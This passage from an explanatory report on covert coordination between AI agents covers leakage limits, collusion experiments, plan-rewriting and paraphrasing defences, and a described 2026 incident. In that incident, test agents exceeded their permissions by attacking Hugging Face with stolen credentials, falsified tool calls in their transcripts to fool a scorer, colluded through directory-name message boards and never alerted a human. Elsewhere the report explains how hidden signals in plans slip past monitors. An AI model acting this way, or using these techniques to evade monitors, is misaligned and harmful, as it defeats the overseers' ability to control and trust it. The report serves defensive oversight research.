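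The same number of leaked bits can be harmless or disastrous. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) describes 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords and a program that reveals one of them. The chance of guessing the entire list rises from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$, which is still negligible. The chance of guessing at least one user's password rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits, so Alvim and colleagues argue for also measuring the difference between the probabilities before and after the leak.

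Average measures of leakage can mislead an overseer too. Issa and colleagues use an example from Geoffrey Smith, applied here to a 64-bit key. One channel reveals the whole key one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. Another always reveals nine bits of the key. Measured by mutual information, which is an average, the nine-bit channel leaks slightly more (9 bits against 8.2). But an adversary with one guess has at least a one-in-eight chance of finding the key with the first channel, and only a one-in-$2^{55}$ chance with the second. Counting the assignments a worker can distinguish avoids this mistake, because the logarithm of that number is also an upper limit on maximal leakage.

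Alvim and colleagues also describe an earlier result, the Miracle Theorem, that extends the limit from guesses to any payoff between 0 and 1. If the payoff is the harm done to the shop, one bit can at most double the expected harm a worker could do without a signal. This is a weak limit on harm, because a worker willing to get caught can already do a lot unaided. If it leaves a flaw every week, the flaw gets through in the one week in ten without a review. A signal doesn't raise that rate, but it lets the worker behave perfectly in the other nine weeks, so the company never catches it and keeps giving it work.

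The theorem doesn't cover this benefit, because its ratio only makes sense when payoffs are never negative, and getting caught is a loss. When the risk of getting caught outweighs the possible gain, a worker without a signal does nothing and gains nothing. A signal can raise its expected payoff above zero, but a ratio can't express that increase because the original payoff is zero.

### What the worker has to know

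A worker can't use the bit unless it can tell which fact the bit refers to. Lampson's owner could have agreed on a code with the author of the service beforehand, but an orchestrator can't do that with a worker that starts with no memory. If eight facts seemed equally worth signalling, the orchestrator would need three more bits to identify the right one.

Schroeder de Witt argues that models with a shared sense of what matters can settle which fact a signal conveys without using any capacity. The experiments on focal points support this only partly, because the models' average scores were too low for a dependable code. But nearly every pair matched on a few questions, and "will anyone check this?" could be such a question. An overseer could test this the same way they would test the list of modules, by asking the worker model which fact about a job a colleague would most want to pass on.

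The worker must also be disposed to act on the signal. The strategic confinement argument includes no estimate of how likely that is, because it concerns the worst case that a security guarantee has to exclude.

### Signals and accidents

An innocent plan can also contain the signal by chance. Suppose one innocent plan in eight has the feature that means "proceed". A worker that relies on this feature will then misbehave in one innocent task in eight, even though the orchestrator didn't intend a signal and the company may well be reviewing the code. Over 40 innocent tasks, the worker would misbehave about five times, with only a 0.5% chance of never misbehaving.

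A rarer feature appears by chance less often, but signaling with it uses up more of the orchestrator's free choices. If a fraction $q$ of equally good plans have the feature, an orchestrator that signals with it must choose from only those plans, which uses up $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of free choice. The table shows this tradeoff for the migration's 1,800 combinations of assignment and order. It assumes that one task in 100 carries a real signal, that the worker detects every real signal, and that honest orchestrators use all 1,800 plans equally often.

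| Innocent plans with the feature | Bits used | Plans still available | Share of apparent signals that are real |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 900 | 2% |
| 1 in 8 | 3 | 225 | 7% |
| 1 in 64 | 6 | 28 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | about 2 | 91% |

With a one-in-eight feature, about 13 out of 14 apparent signals are accidents. If a worker loses 19 times as much by getting caught as it gains by succeeding, and every accident gets it caught, acting on a signal is worth the risk only if the feature is rarer than 1 in 1,881. The migration doesn't have that many combinations of assignment and order. A single worker also sees only its own two subtasks, their order and the state of the shared code, and the rarest feature it could observe in these would still occur by chance in one plan out of 300. Labels would allow rarer features, so wording is more of a worry than order.

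These figures apply to a worker that doesn't know whether its orchestrator is taking part. If the same orchestrator writes every plan and always takes part, it can avoid the feature whenever it means "do not", so the feature never appears by accident and one bit is enough. Accidental appearances therefore protect a company more when many of its plans come from honest orchestrators, people or ordinary software.

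An overseer can also make signals harder to read by making accidental ones more common, but this may slow down honest work. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) analyses a database that accepts an update only if all its users agree. One user could signal by refusing, but the others sometimes refuse for innocent reasons. If there are 13 others and each refuses 10% of the time, at least one refuses innocently in 75% of cases, which makes the signal hard to read. However, an honest update then takes almost five attempts on average. Randomising a choice between equally good options slows work much less.

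Coincidences also make the overseer's job harder. The US National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide to covert channels, one of the *Rainbow Books*, warns that false detections can make it impossible to tell innocent activity from covert use. If an honest orchestrator chose at random, each migration plan would have a 1-in-1,800 chance of being chosen, so a rare plan is suspicious only if the overseer had decided beforehand which features to look for.

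### Smaller channels or different incentives

Security engineers knew long before 2026 that capacity doesn't measure harm. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel in which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 units of time. They proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion", which sets limits on the length of the message a system may leak, how accurately it may leak and how quickly.

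The guide in *The Rainbow Books* shows that the acceptable leak rate depends on the secret. In a system that processes 10,000 satellite images, a leak of 10,000 bits per second may be tolerable, because it reveals at most 18 images in an hour. But 0.1 bits per second is too fast for a 64-bit key that stays in use for eight hours, because the whole key would leak in less than 11 minutes. The guide suggests 0.002 bits per second for the key, so that leaking all of it takes at least eight hours. A single bit still takes only a little over eight minutes to leak at that rate.

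Schroeder de Witt would rather shape incentives and what he calls the epistemic conditions of coordination, meaning the information the agents have in common and what stands out to them. In the migration, the company could hold a lottery after the work is finished to decide whether to review the code. The orchestrator then couldn't signal to its workers whether the code would be reviewed, however many bits its plan could carry. The company could also catch more of the workers that misbehave, or limit the damage a single worker can do even if a signal gets through.

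This approach is stronger when one fact determines most of the harm and the company can hide it from the orchestrator. But the lottery hides only one fact. The orchestrator may also know which module has the weakest tests, and may need that information to plan the work. Incentives help only if the worker responds to them, and it isn't obvious what a model that exists for one task has to lose. Schroeder de Witt says it is far from clear what tools could control common knowledge or salience.

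Cutting capacity works better when the harm is spread over many bits, as with a customer database or a long key. It also doesn't require knowing the models' goals. It is more effective against short signals than the strategic confinement argument implies, because an orchestrator with fewer free choices has fewer rare features to use as signals. A worker that can't assume its orchestrator is taking part will therefore make more mistakes. Cutting capacity is least effective when the orchestrator always takes part and the worker can assume this, because they then need only one bit.

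Schroeder de Witt expects more capable models to help the agents more than the overseer, even though the overseer can use them too. He thinks better models mainly help the overseer monitor the agents and shrink their channels, while helping the agents turn whatever capacity remains into coordinated action. Agents that can authenticate their messages could also defeat a test in which the overseer poses as a collaborator. That test still works in the migration as long as workers start fresh and share no secret with the orchestrator, because a worker then can't tell whether the orchestrator or the overseer wrote its assignment.

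## Whether models join in: audits and the incidents of 2026

A worker that understands a covert signal may still ignore it. In the experiments on focal points and hidden signals, researchers gave the models a goal and counted how often they reached it. This measured the models' ability, not their disposition, which is what they do when they could work against the overseer and nobody has told them to. An overseer who wants a guarantee has to assume that models will join in whenever they can, but one who is deciding how much protection to use needs some idea of how often they do.

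### Two agents with a private channel

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tested disposition by giving two agents in a team a way to talk that the others couldn't see. They posed the team's job as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent controls some of the decisions and one formula scores the combined result:

$$F(\mathbf{x})=\sum_k f_k(\mathbf{x}_{S_k})$$

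Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the full set of decisions, and each $f_k$ scores only the decisions in the group $S_k$.

One of their three jobs is a lot like dividing up the migration. Agents playing software engineers divide up tasks like those in Jira, a program for tracking such work. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours, and all of them can see how much effort each task needs and how urgent it is. The agents talk for several rounds, and then each claims one task or none. The score rises with the number and urgency of the tasks claimed. It falls with the effort of doing them, and falls further if two agents claim the same task.

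Because the score is a formula, the researchers could measure collusion from the agents' actions alone. The team's regret is the gap between the best score and the one it got, $F(\mathbf{x}^*)-F(\mathbf{x})$. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice:

$$\delta_i=\max_{x_i'}\, r_i(x_i',\mathbf{x}_{-i})-r_i(\mathbf{x})$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's share of the reward and $\mathbf{x}_{-i}$ is what everyone else chose. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. If the pair could each have earned 1 more point and the others 3 more on average, the advantage is 2. An overseer could calculate this without transcripts, but would have to know which agents to suspect.

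Nakamura and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. They picked the pair at random, described the private channel in the same way as the public one and left the task instructions unchanged. In a second condition, they also told the pair that it was a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward. These are the results for 19 models, compared with teams that had no private channel:

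| Change | Channel only | Channel and instruction |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by 1 point or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

If the channel made no difference, the advantage would still rise in 11 or more models about a third of the time, while chance would produce 15 or more only about 1% of the time. The averages show the same pattern. With the channel alone, the collusion rating rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. A longer run with GPT-4.1 mini found a significant gain of 2.18, but Nakamura and colleagues chose that model for its large effect in the shorter run, and they call the result exploratory.

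Even the higher rating may not mean much. In one example of a private message, an agent says which task it is claiming, suggests a cheaper one for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates. A helpful colleague might write the same thing. The channel also let the pair communicate more, and the researchers say they can't fully separate the effects of secrecy and extra communication.

This is somewhat reassuring for the company with the migration. Models with a private channel didn't reliably use it to gain an advantage, even though such a channel can carry far more than the 10.8 bits in the plan's assignment and order. But most of them did once they had a reason to, so the result is not very reassuring about an orchestrator and a worker that already share a harmful goal.

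### Planning to collude and doing it

Nakamura and colleagues describe a partly disloyal agent as one that behaves as if it were maximising

$$(1-\lambda)F_n+\lambda F_c$$

where $F_n$ is the team's official score and $F_c$ is the coalition's. A loyal agent has a $\lambda$ of 0, and an agent that cares only about the coalition has a $\lambda$ of 1. The instructions set one value, and the agent's behaviour may imply another. Unprompted collusion means that the instructions set $\lambda$ to 0 and the behaviour implies something higher.

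Some agents told to collude planned to do so but then chose actions that hardly favoured the coalition, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". To check whether other agents had taken the best tasks first, the researchers let a colluding pair of Kimi K2 agents go first. The pair did no better, which suggests that good tasks were available and the agents didn't take them. Aggressive instructions to deceive the other agents raised the coalition advantage less than a simple instruction to maximise the pair's reward.

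An overseer who judged agents only by their messages would therefore accuse some pairs that gained nothing. The overseer could also miss pairs that gained without saying anything suspicious, since the models with higher collusion ratings weren't the ones with larger gains. Still, when a monitor read the private channel and reported any collusion to the whole team, the coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. That remedy isn't available when agents communicate only through the order of two subtasks.

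An agent's position also made a large difference. In a simulated hospital network, one agent distributed supplies among the departments. When the researchers told a coalition that included this agent to favour itself covertly, its members had low regret (0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the whole system did about as well as an honest one. Coalitions of ordinary departments had much higher regret (0.2 to 0.32). An orchestrator, like the supply agent, decides who gets what, so an overseer might see nothing wrong in the overall results if it colluded with its workers.

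In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reused the Jira job in a broader set of security tests and configured some agents to collude. The coalitions earned no more than a fair share, whichever model the researchers used and however they connected the agents. In one set of runs without any defence, coalition members earned 6.1 points less on average than the other agents.

Collusion worked better in programming, where two colluding agents working on the same code succeeded in their attack in 30% of runs. A monitor that judged each action separately did not change this rate, although it reduced the success rate of a single compromised agent from 72% to 12%. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own. The researchers gave the agents the goal of colluding, so these results measure their ability to do it. They still matter to an overseer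 who plans to check the migration one subtask at a time.

### Messages in directory names

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report.

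OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they could all install software from the same store. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Agents that found such notes began leaving their own, and the store became a message board. The agents left these notes using credentials OpenAI had given them.

The agents' heavy use of the store crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI then withdrew the shared credentials from new jobs and switched to an empty store, which erased the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had discovered that they could create directories in the new store and write messages in the directory names, which they did. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700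 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

A name can carry much more than the 2 bits in a choice among four sensible labels. The agents sent about 5,000 files through directory names, splitting each file across many names because name length was limited. Removing the first board had little effect, since the agents had another within about a day of restarting.

However, these messages were mostly abbreviated English in which agents asked for help, shared results and gave each other work, and anyone who listed the directories could have read them. They weren't hidden the way an orchestrator might hide a signal in a plan, so the incident provides little evidence about whether a worker would notice a signal in a name that looks ordinary.

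The incident shows how long explicit messages can last when nobody looks at them or understands their importance. According to OpenAI, staff who followed up an alert on 27 June had already linked it to a test that was using the store as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the crash a week later, incident-response leaders still didn't recognise the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity behind the Hugging Face attack on 19 July, eleven days after the new board appeared.

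The board also gives some evidence about how agents settle on a convention. On 9 July one agent created a directory as its personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Within minutes, it tried to answer a third agent through that agent's mailbox, which didn't exist. The first two agents probably ran on the same model, so it isn't surprising that they came up with the same convention, but this didn't mean that others already followed it. Mailboxes became common only after agents saw and copied them. An orchestrator and a worker that relied on a shared sense of what a signal means couldn't learn from each other in this way.

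### A coordinator nobody appointed

The agent that started the new board had a task it couldn't complete. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, took over its notes and began to direct other agents. It sent hundreds of assignments, which Wijk and colleagues estimate at about 10% of assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

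Some of these assignments were experiments to find out how the automated scorer worked, and some of the experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers that had little of their budget left. One volunteer wrote in its reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to postpone the experiment, but gave in when another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

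This matters to an overseer who hopes to deter workers with penalties. In the email game, a player refuses to act if it has too much to lose by acting alone, but here some agents gave up their chance of completing their own task because a peer asked them to. Incentives still had some influence. Many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments withdrew when it judged the risk to its own task too high.

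The coordinator's role differs from an orchestrator's in that nobody had appointed it and the other agents were free to ignore it. It also wasn't one of the main leaders of the attack on Hugging Face, which other agents coordinated. For 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model list the reasons each agent gave in its transcript. An agent could have several:

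| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| :- | -: |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

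The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack looked useful to them, and only a quarter joined partly because of an assignment. Workers might be more likely to obey an official orchestrator, since their whole job is to do what they are assigned, but we can't tell from this incident how much more likely.

### Who joined and who refused

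While the attack was spreading, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them joined in. That rate isn't the probability that an ordinary worker would join, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the ones that found the board were usually those with impossible tasks. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. An agent with such a task had a reason to look for a way to cheat, and it treated Hugging Face as a possible source of clues about the scorer. A worker that can finish its part of the migration honestly lacks that reason.

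On the other hand, nobody told these agents to collude, whereas Nakamura and colleagues had to tell theirs to do so to get a clear effect. Trying to pass an impossible task was enough to give hundreds of agents a common goal. Ordinary companies also assign impossible tasks by accident. For example, an orchestrator could instruct a worker to make an incorrect test pass.

The models were also unusual. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had turned off some of its cybersecurity safeguards for the tests.

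Training may also explain part of the behaviour. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases. OpenAI adds that it had trained the research agents while the earlier board existed. Either experience could have taught a model to look for peers and do what they ask, but Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate this because it was outside their agreed scope. The incident is still relevant even if training contributed, because a company that sells orchestrators has good reason to train its models to collaborate, so ordinary workers may have the same habit.

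At least one agent noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but it went on using stolen credentials. Peers could encourage restraint as well as misconduct. When a third agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, a peer vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the email was never sent.

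Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". At most 53 of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and it isn't known how many of those refused on principle.

None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it, and they decided against it because reporting wasn't part of the task and they saw no easy way to do it. The company running the migration could address both reasons by giving every worker a simple way to report suspicious assignments and instructing it to do so. This wouldn't stop a worker inclined to join in, but it would let the overseer see when an honest worker refuses.

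The company could also test how willing its own worker model is to join in. In a test copy of the shop, it could tell workers openly that nobody will review the code this week and that another agent would like them to leave out a security check. If none of 100 workers complied, the true rate under those conditions would probably be below 3%. Workers have no signal to decode in this test, so it measures only willingness. The result isn't conclusive, because a worker might refuse a blatant request but accept a subtle one, or might behave better because it detects that it is being tested.

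### Reading the records afterwards

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues report that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and, by their own estimate, used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models to analyse the transcripts and messages. OpenAI provided the credits free of charge and could redact non-public information from the published report. The investigators say they note any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

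The investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators found no case in which the model lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. An overseer who uses one copy of an untrusted model to read another copy's transcripts faces the same difficulty.

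The transcripts weren't entirely accurate either. About 7% contained falsified tool calls, in which the record showed one command while the agent ran another. The agents developed this technique to fool the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They seldom wrote about hiding anything from people. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to recognise, but they could have missed more careful falsifications. The agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, and the steps they took to set up falsified calls remained visible in the transcripts.

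## Rewriting and standardising plans

An overseer who can't rely on reading transcripts afterwards can still change a plan before any worker sees it. If the company's own software chooses the order of the subtasks, the orchestrator can't use that order to signal to the workers.

### Redrawing the free choices

Suppose a trusted program takes the orchestrator's plan, works out what the task requires, and picks one of the equally good plans without regard to which one the orchestrator wrote. Call the requirements $R$, and let $W$ again be everything the worker sees. The orchestrator can then affect what the worker sees only through $R$, so for any private fact $T$,

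$$I(T;W)\leq I(T;R)$$

If the requirements are the same in weeks with and without a code review, the right side is zero and the worker can learn nothing about the review from the assignment. The overseer doesn't need to know whether the models had a signalling code or what it was.

The program can choose at random or make the same choice every time. Both remove the signal, but they have different effects on a worker that still looks for it. In the migration, 4 of the 20 possible orders put C2 before O1. If worker 1 takes "C2 first" to mean "proceed", random draws will trigger it in one migration out of five, whether or not there is a review. Since the company reviews the code nine weeks out of ten, it should soon catch the worker. A fixed order that starts with O1 would never trigger the worker, so it is better for avoiding damage but worse for exposing a bad worker.

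The orchestrator has to be unable to influence the random draw. Claude Code doesn't let a plan draw random numbers, so the company would have to run its program between planning and launch. The program should also draw only once per plan, because an orchestrator that could reject a draw and get another could again influence the result.

Redrawing only some of the plans gives partial protection. For example, a worker might start out assuming a 10% chance that nobody will review the code. If the orchestrator always puts C2 first when there is no review and O1 first otherwise, a worker that sees C2 first can be sure there is no review. If the company redraws half of its plans at random and the worker can't tell which, seeing C2 first implies only a 40% chance of no review. That chance falls to 15% if the company redraws nine plans out of ten, and to the original 10% if it redraws all of them.

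### Applying this to the migration

Different operations remove different choices. The bits in this table are the most each choice could carry in the migration's plan:

| Operation | Choice it removes | Bits | What still reaches the worker |
| :- | :- | -: | :- |
| Canonical form | Layout, comments and order of listing | not counted | The subtasks and their dependencies |
| Neutral labels | Four verbs for each of six subtasks | 12 | The kind of work and the part of the shop |
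| Random order | 20 orders | 4.3 | The dependencies |
| Fixed schedule | Pauses before a start | up to 3.7 per start | Delays when a subtask overruns |
| Paraphrasing | Wording of the descriptions | no useful limit | The meaning, and perhaps some of the wording |

A canonical form is a fixed way of writing a plan, so that equivalent plans look identical. The program reduces each subtask to a few fields, such as the kind of work (define, rewrite or test), the part of the shop and the subtasks it must wait for. It then rewrites the plan from those fields. The orders chain and the customers chain have the same shape, so the program needs a rule for which to list first. Alphabetical order by table name would work, since those names come from the shop's existing code and not from the orchestrator. The program can build the labels from the same fields, so that "orders 2" replaces whichever verb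 the orchestrator picked.

The program can randomise the order by picking three of the six positions at random for the orders chain, which makes all 20 possible orders equally likely. If a larger plan has too many orders to list, the program can instead pick at random, at each step, from the subtasks that are ready to start. This favours some orders over others: in the migration, it would finish the orders chain first one time in eight instead of one time in 20. The bias doesn't matter here because the probabilities don't depend on what the orchestrator wrote. The random order also determines how much of the shared code is finished when worker 1 starts, so that amount no longer carries information either.

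The orchestrator supplies the dependencies, so they need checking. If it lists O3 as a prerequisite for C1, only one order is possible and the program can't redraw it. The company can ignore any dependency that an engineer can't confirm, or that doesn't match the files each subtask reads and writes.

On a fixed schedule, the program starts subtasks at preset times. If each subtask takes between 20 and 30 minutes, the program can start one every half hour, and the migration takes 175 minutes on average instead of 150. When a subtask overruns, the next one waits for the following slot. A worker might notice the gap, but the orchestrator can cause an overrun only by changing the work.

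A similar random draw can assign subtasks to workers, if the company takes that decision away from the orchestrator. A trusted model can paraphrase the subtask descriptions and drop phrases the work doesn't need. But it has no list of acceptable descriptions, so it can't pick one at random the way a program picks an order. It has to start from the orchestrator's text, and its paraphrase may still depend on how the orchestrator wrote the original.

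### Minimal requisite fidelity

Network engineers use the warden from the prisoners' problem in a similar way. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) separates passive techniques, which only monitor traffic for signs of a hidden channel, from active ones, in which the warden changes the traffic as it passes.

*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2002) uses the idea of minimal requisite fidelity to determine how much a warden should change. This is the degree of accuracy that users can accept and that still destroys covert communication. The warden preserves what the legitimate use needs and alters everything else, without first deciding whether a given message is suspicious. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a system that routes all traffic through such wardens to strip out "extraneous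 or ambiguous information".

Fisk and colleagues built their warden into a firewall and concentrated on the internet's basic protocols, where published rules define what each part of a message means. A warden can add noise to a picture as long as people wouldn't notice, but noise in a protocol can break the connection. However, a protocol's rules determine exactly what the warden may change, whereas the limit for pictures depends on human perception. The warden can therefore eliminate certain hidden channels in protocols completely and with high assurance.

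A plan contains both kinds of material. Its dependencies, labels and start times are like a protocol, because the company can write down what they have to convey. Its descriptions are more like pictures, because a rewritten description must still let the worker do the job, and nobody has rules for that.

An active warden may be able to disrupt a signal with few changes. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, studied hidden channels that have no secret key to protect them, as is the case for an orchestrator and a worker that starts fresh. They found that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover, the innocent material that carries the message. If the cover is four times as long, the warden needs at most about twice as many changes, so spreading a message over more text makes it more fragile.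 The result concerns long covers, however, and may not apply to text as short as six subtask descriptions.

### The spectrum auctions

People have signalled to each other in public through choices left open to them, and a regulator has tried to stop this by standardising those choices. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells licences to use radio frequencies. Between August 1996 and January 1997 it auctioned 1,479 of them at once, three in each of 493 numbered markets. Bidding lasted 275 rounds, and after each round the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. Bids often ran to millions of dollars, but bidders could choose them to the dollar, so changing the last three digits barely affected the price.

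Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe how two telephone companies, USWest and McLeod, kept outbidding each other for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. USWest then bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the leading bidder for 35 rounds. USWest was apparently threatening to make McLeod pay more elsewhere unless it gave up Rochester. After USWest made more bids of this kind in other markets, McLeod stopped bidding on Rochester and USWest won it.

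The two economists searched all 23,157 bids for this pattern and found 37 bouts of retaliation they considered clear enough to count. Bidders put market numbers in the digits in 23 of these, and won the licence they wanted in 12 of those 23. In the other 14 they retaliated with ordinary amounts, and won in 7. The sample is small, but the digits seem to have made little difference, and a sudden bid on a rival's licence was often a clear enough message by itself.

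Many suspicious bid endings meant nothing. A company called NorthCoast ended its bids in 011 as a sort of signature, and in earlier auctions the telephone company GTE ended its bids in the digits that spell GTE on a telephone keypad. From its sixteenth auction onwards, the FCC had bidders choose from a short menu of amounts, at first usually nine, so they no longer controlled the digits and the FCC didn't have to work out which endings were signals. In 2008 the FCC also hid the bidders' names until the auction ended. *Collusive Bidding* (2000), a companion article by Cramton and Schwartz, had linked the signalling to the full disclosure of bidding information. The FCC's *Auction of 700 MHz Band Licenses Scheduled for January 24, 2008* (2007) explains that hiding names should make anti-competitive bidding harder, including bids meant to keep newcomers out.

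*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compares four large auctions held under different rules. In this comparison, a jump bid is a bid more than 5% above the lowest amount the FCC would accept.

| Auction | Amounts | Names | Bids at the minimum | Jump bids |
| :- | :- | :- | -: | -: |
| 1995–96 | free | public | 51.3% | 4.3% |
| 2000–01 | menu | public | 98.9% | 1.0% |
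| 2006 | menu | public | 98.5% | 1.1% |
| 2008 | menu | hidden | 99.97% | 0.03% |

A choice among nine bid amounts could still carry 3.2 bits. But in 2000–01 about 99% of bids were for the lowest amount, so the entropy of the choice was at most about 0.12 bits. Bidders could also send a message by raising their own leading bid. Such bids fell from 2% of the total in the first auction to 0.1% in 2006, then rose to 0.8% in 2008.

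Comparing 2006 with 2008 shows the effect of hiding names most clearly, since both auctions used menus. By their strictest definition, Bajari and Yeo found 38 bouts of retaliation in 2006 and 17 in 2008, although there were more than twice as many bids in 2008. Some of the 17 were probably coincidences, because a bidder who doesn't know who outbid it can hardly know whom to punish. Bajari and Yeo don't claim that the rules caused all of this. The licences, companies and industry changed too, and the two later auctions had much higher minimum opening bids.

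Hiding names also didn't stop observers from guessing who was bidding. RCR Wireless (2008), a trade publication, reported that observers discussed the 2008 auction as confidently as earlier ones. They assumed that Google had bid one group of licences up to $4.6 billion, the price at which the winner would have to open its network to others, and that Verizon had then taken over. They may have been wrong, but they were guessing from the substance of the bids, which the FCC couldn't hide.

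The cost of the original signalling is harder to estimate. Cramton and Schwartz estimated direct losses of $12 million to $18 million on the licences that bidders won after signalling, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. But the six companies that regularly signalled won about 40% of the spectrum. For two of the three types of licence, they paid about $3.06 per person covered, compared with $4.41 for everyone else, after adjusting for differences between markets. They may just have been shrewder bidders, but Cramton and Schwartz suspect that the threat of retaliation kept rivals away. In that case, much of the damage happened where nobody had to send a signal. An overseer who counts only the signals it detects could similarly underestimate the damage from covert coordination.

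MetroPCS, a smaller phone company, opposed the changes, arguing that firms like it couldn't reassure their lenders without knowing who else was bidding. Cramton himself, writing on behalf of AT&T, argued that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. In 2006 the FCC had planned to hide names only if competition looked weak. Its measure of competition came out at 3.04, just above the threshold of 3, so the names stayed public. For 2008 it removed the threshold and hid the names. It also hid them in its later auctions of the 28 GHz and 24 GHz bands, according to *Summary of Competitive Bidding Procedures*, a guide from the law firm Wiley.

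### How well paraphrasing works

The FCC could replace free amounts with a menu, but prose can't be restricted that way. By 2024 Motwani and colleagues had studied how language models could hide information in ordinary text, and researchers were testing paraphrasing as a countermeasure. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained models to conceal reasoning steps in their text. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even the best schemes they built to 3 bits per kilobyte. A 100-word description is about 0.6 kilobytes, so at that rate it could carry just under 2 bits, and the six descriptions in the migration could carry about 11. This is much less than free text can carry, but still enough to send a signal such as "proceed".

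Later results are more mixed. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measured the gap between a message's usefulness to its receiver and its usefulness to an overseer. On one simple task, a model trained to paraphrase reduced the gap. They note that it could do so by making the message less useful to the receiver or more useful to the overseer. The second helps little if nobody reads the paraphrase. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals in the meaning of a text survive ordinary paraphrasing better than signals in its words, and that paraphrasing works much better when the paraphraser is told what kind of variation to remove.

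The most relevant measurements come from a repeated game in *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026). One model played a security provider that knew which of four connections was malicious. It was told to keep this confidential and to summarise a public report that didn't reveal it. A monitor checked every summary before a second model, playing the customer, read it and chose a connection to block. Both models then learned whether the choice was right.

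In ten games between copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the customer started at chance (25%). After 60 rounds it was right 98.8% of the time, and the monitor approved all the final messages. Dineen and colleagues then had another copy of Sol, which saw only the report and the message, rewrite those messages. The customer's accuracy fell to 45%. If its errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers, each message carried 1.9 bits before the rewriting and 0.14 afterwards.

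But the customer had learned to read the original wording. In three fresh games, Dineen and colleagues rewrote every message from the first round onwards. By round 60, the customers in these games were right 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% of the time, which is roughly 0.8 to 1.3 bits per message. Customers in three matching games without rewriting were right 100% of the time. The rewriter had to base each rewrite on the original, so different originals tended to produce different rewrites, and the two players learned to use the differences.

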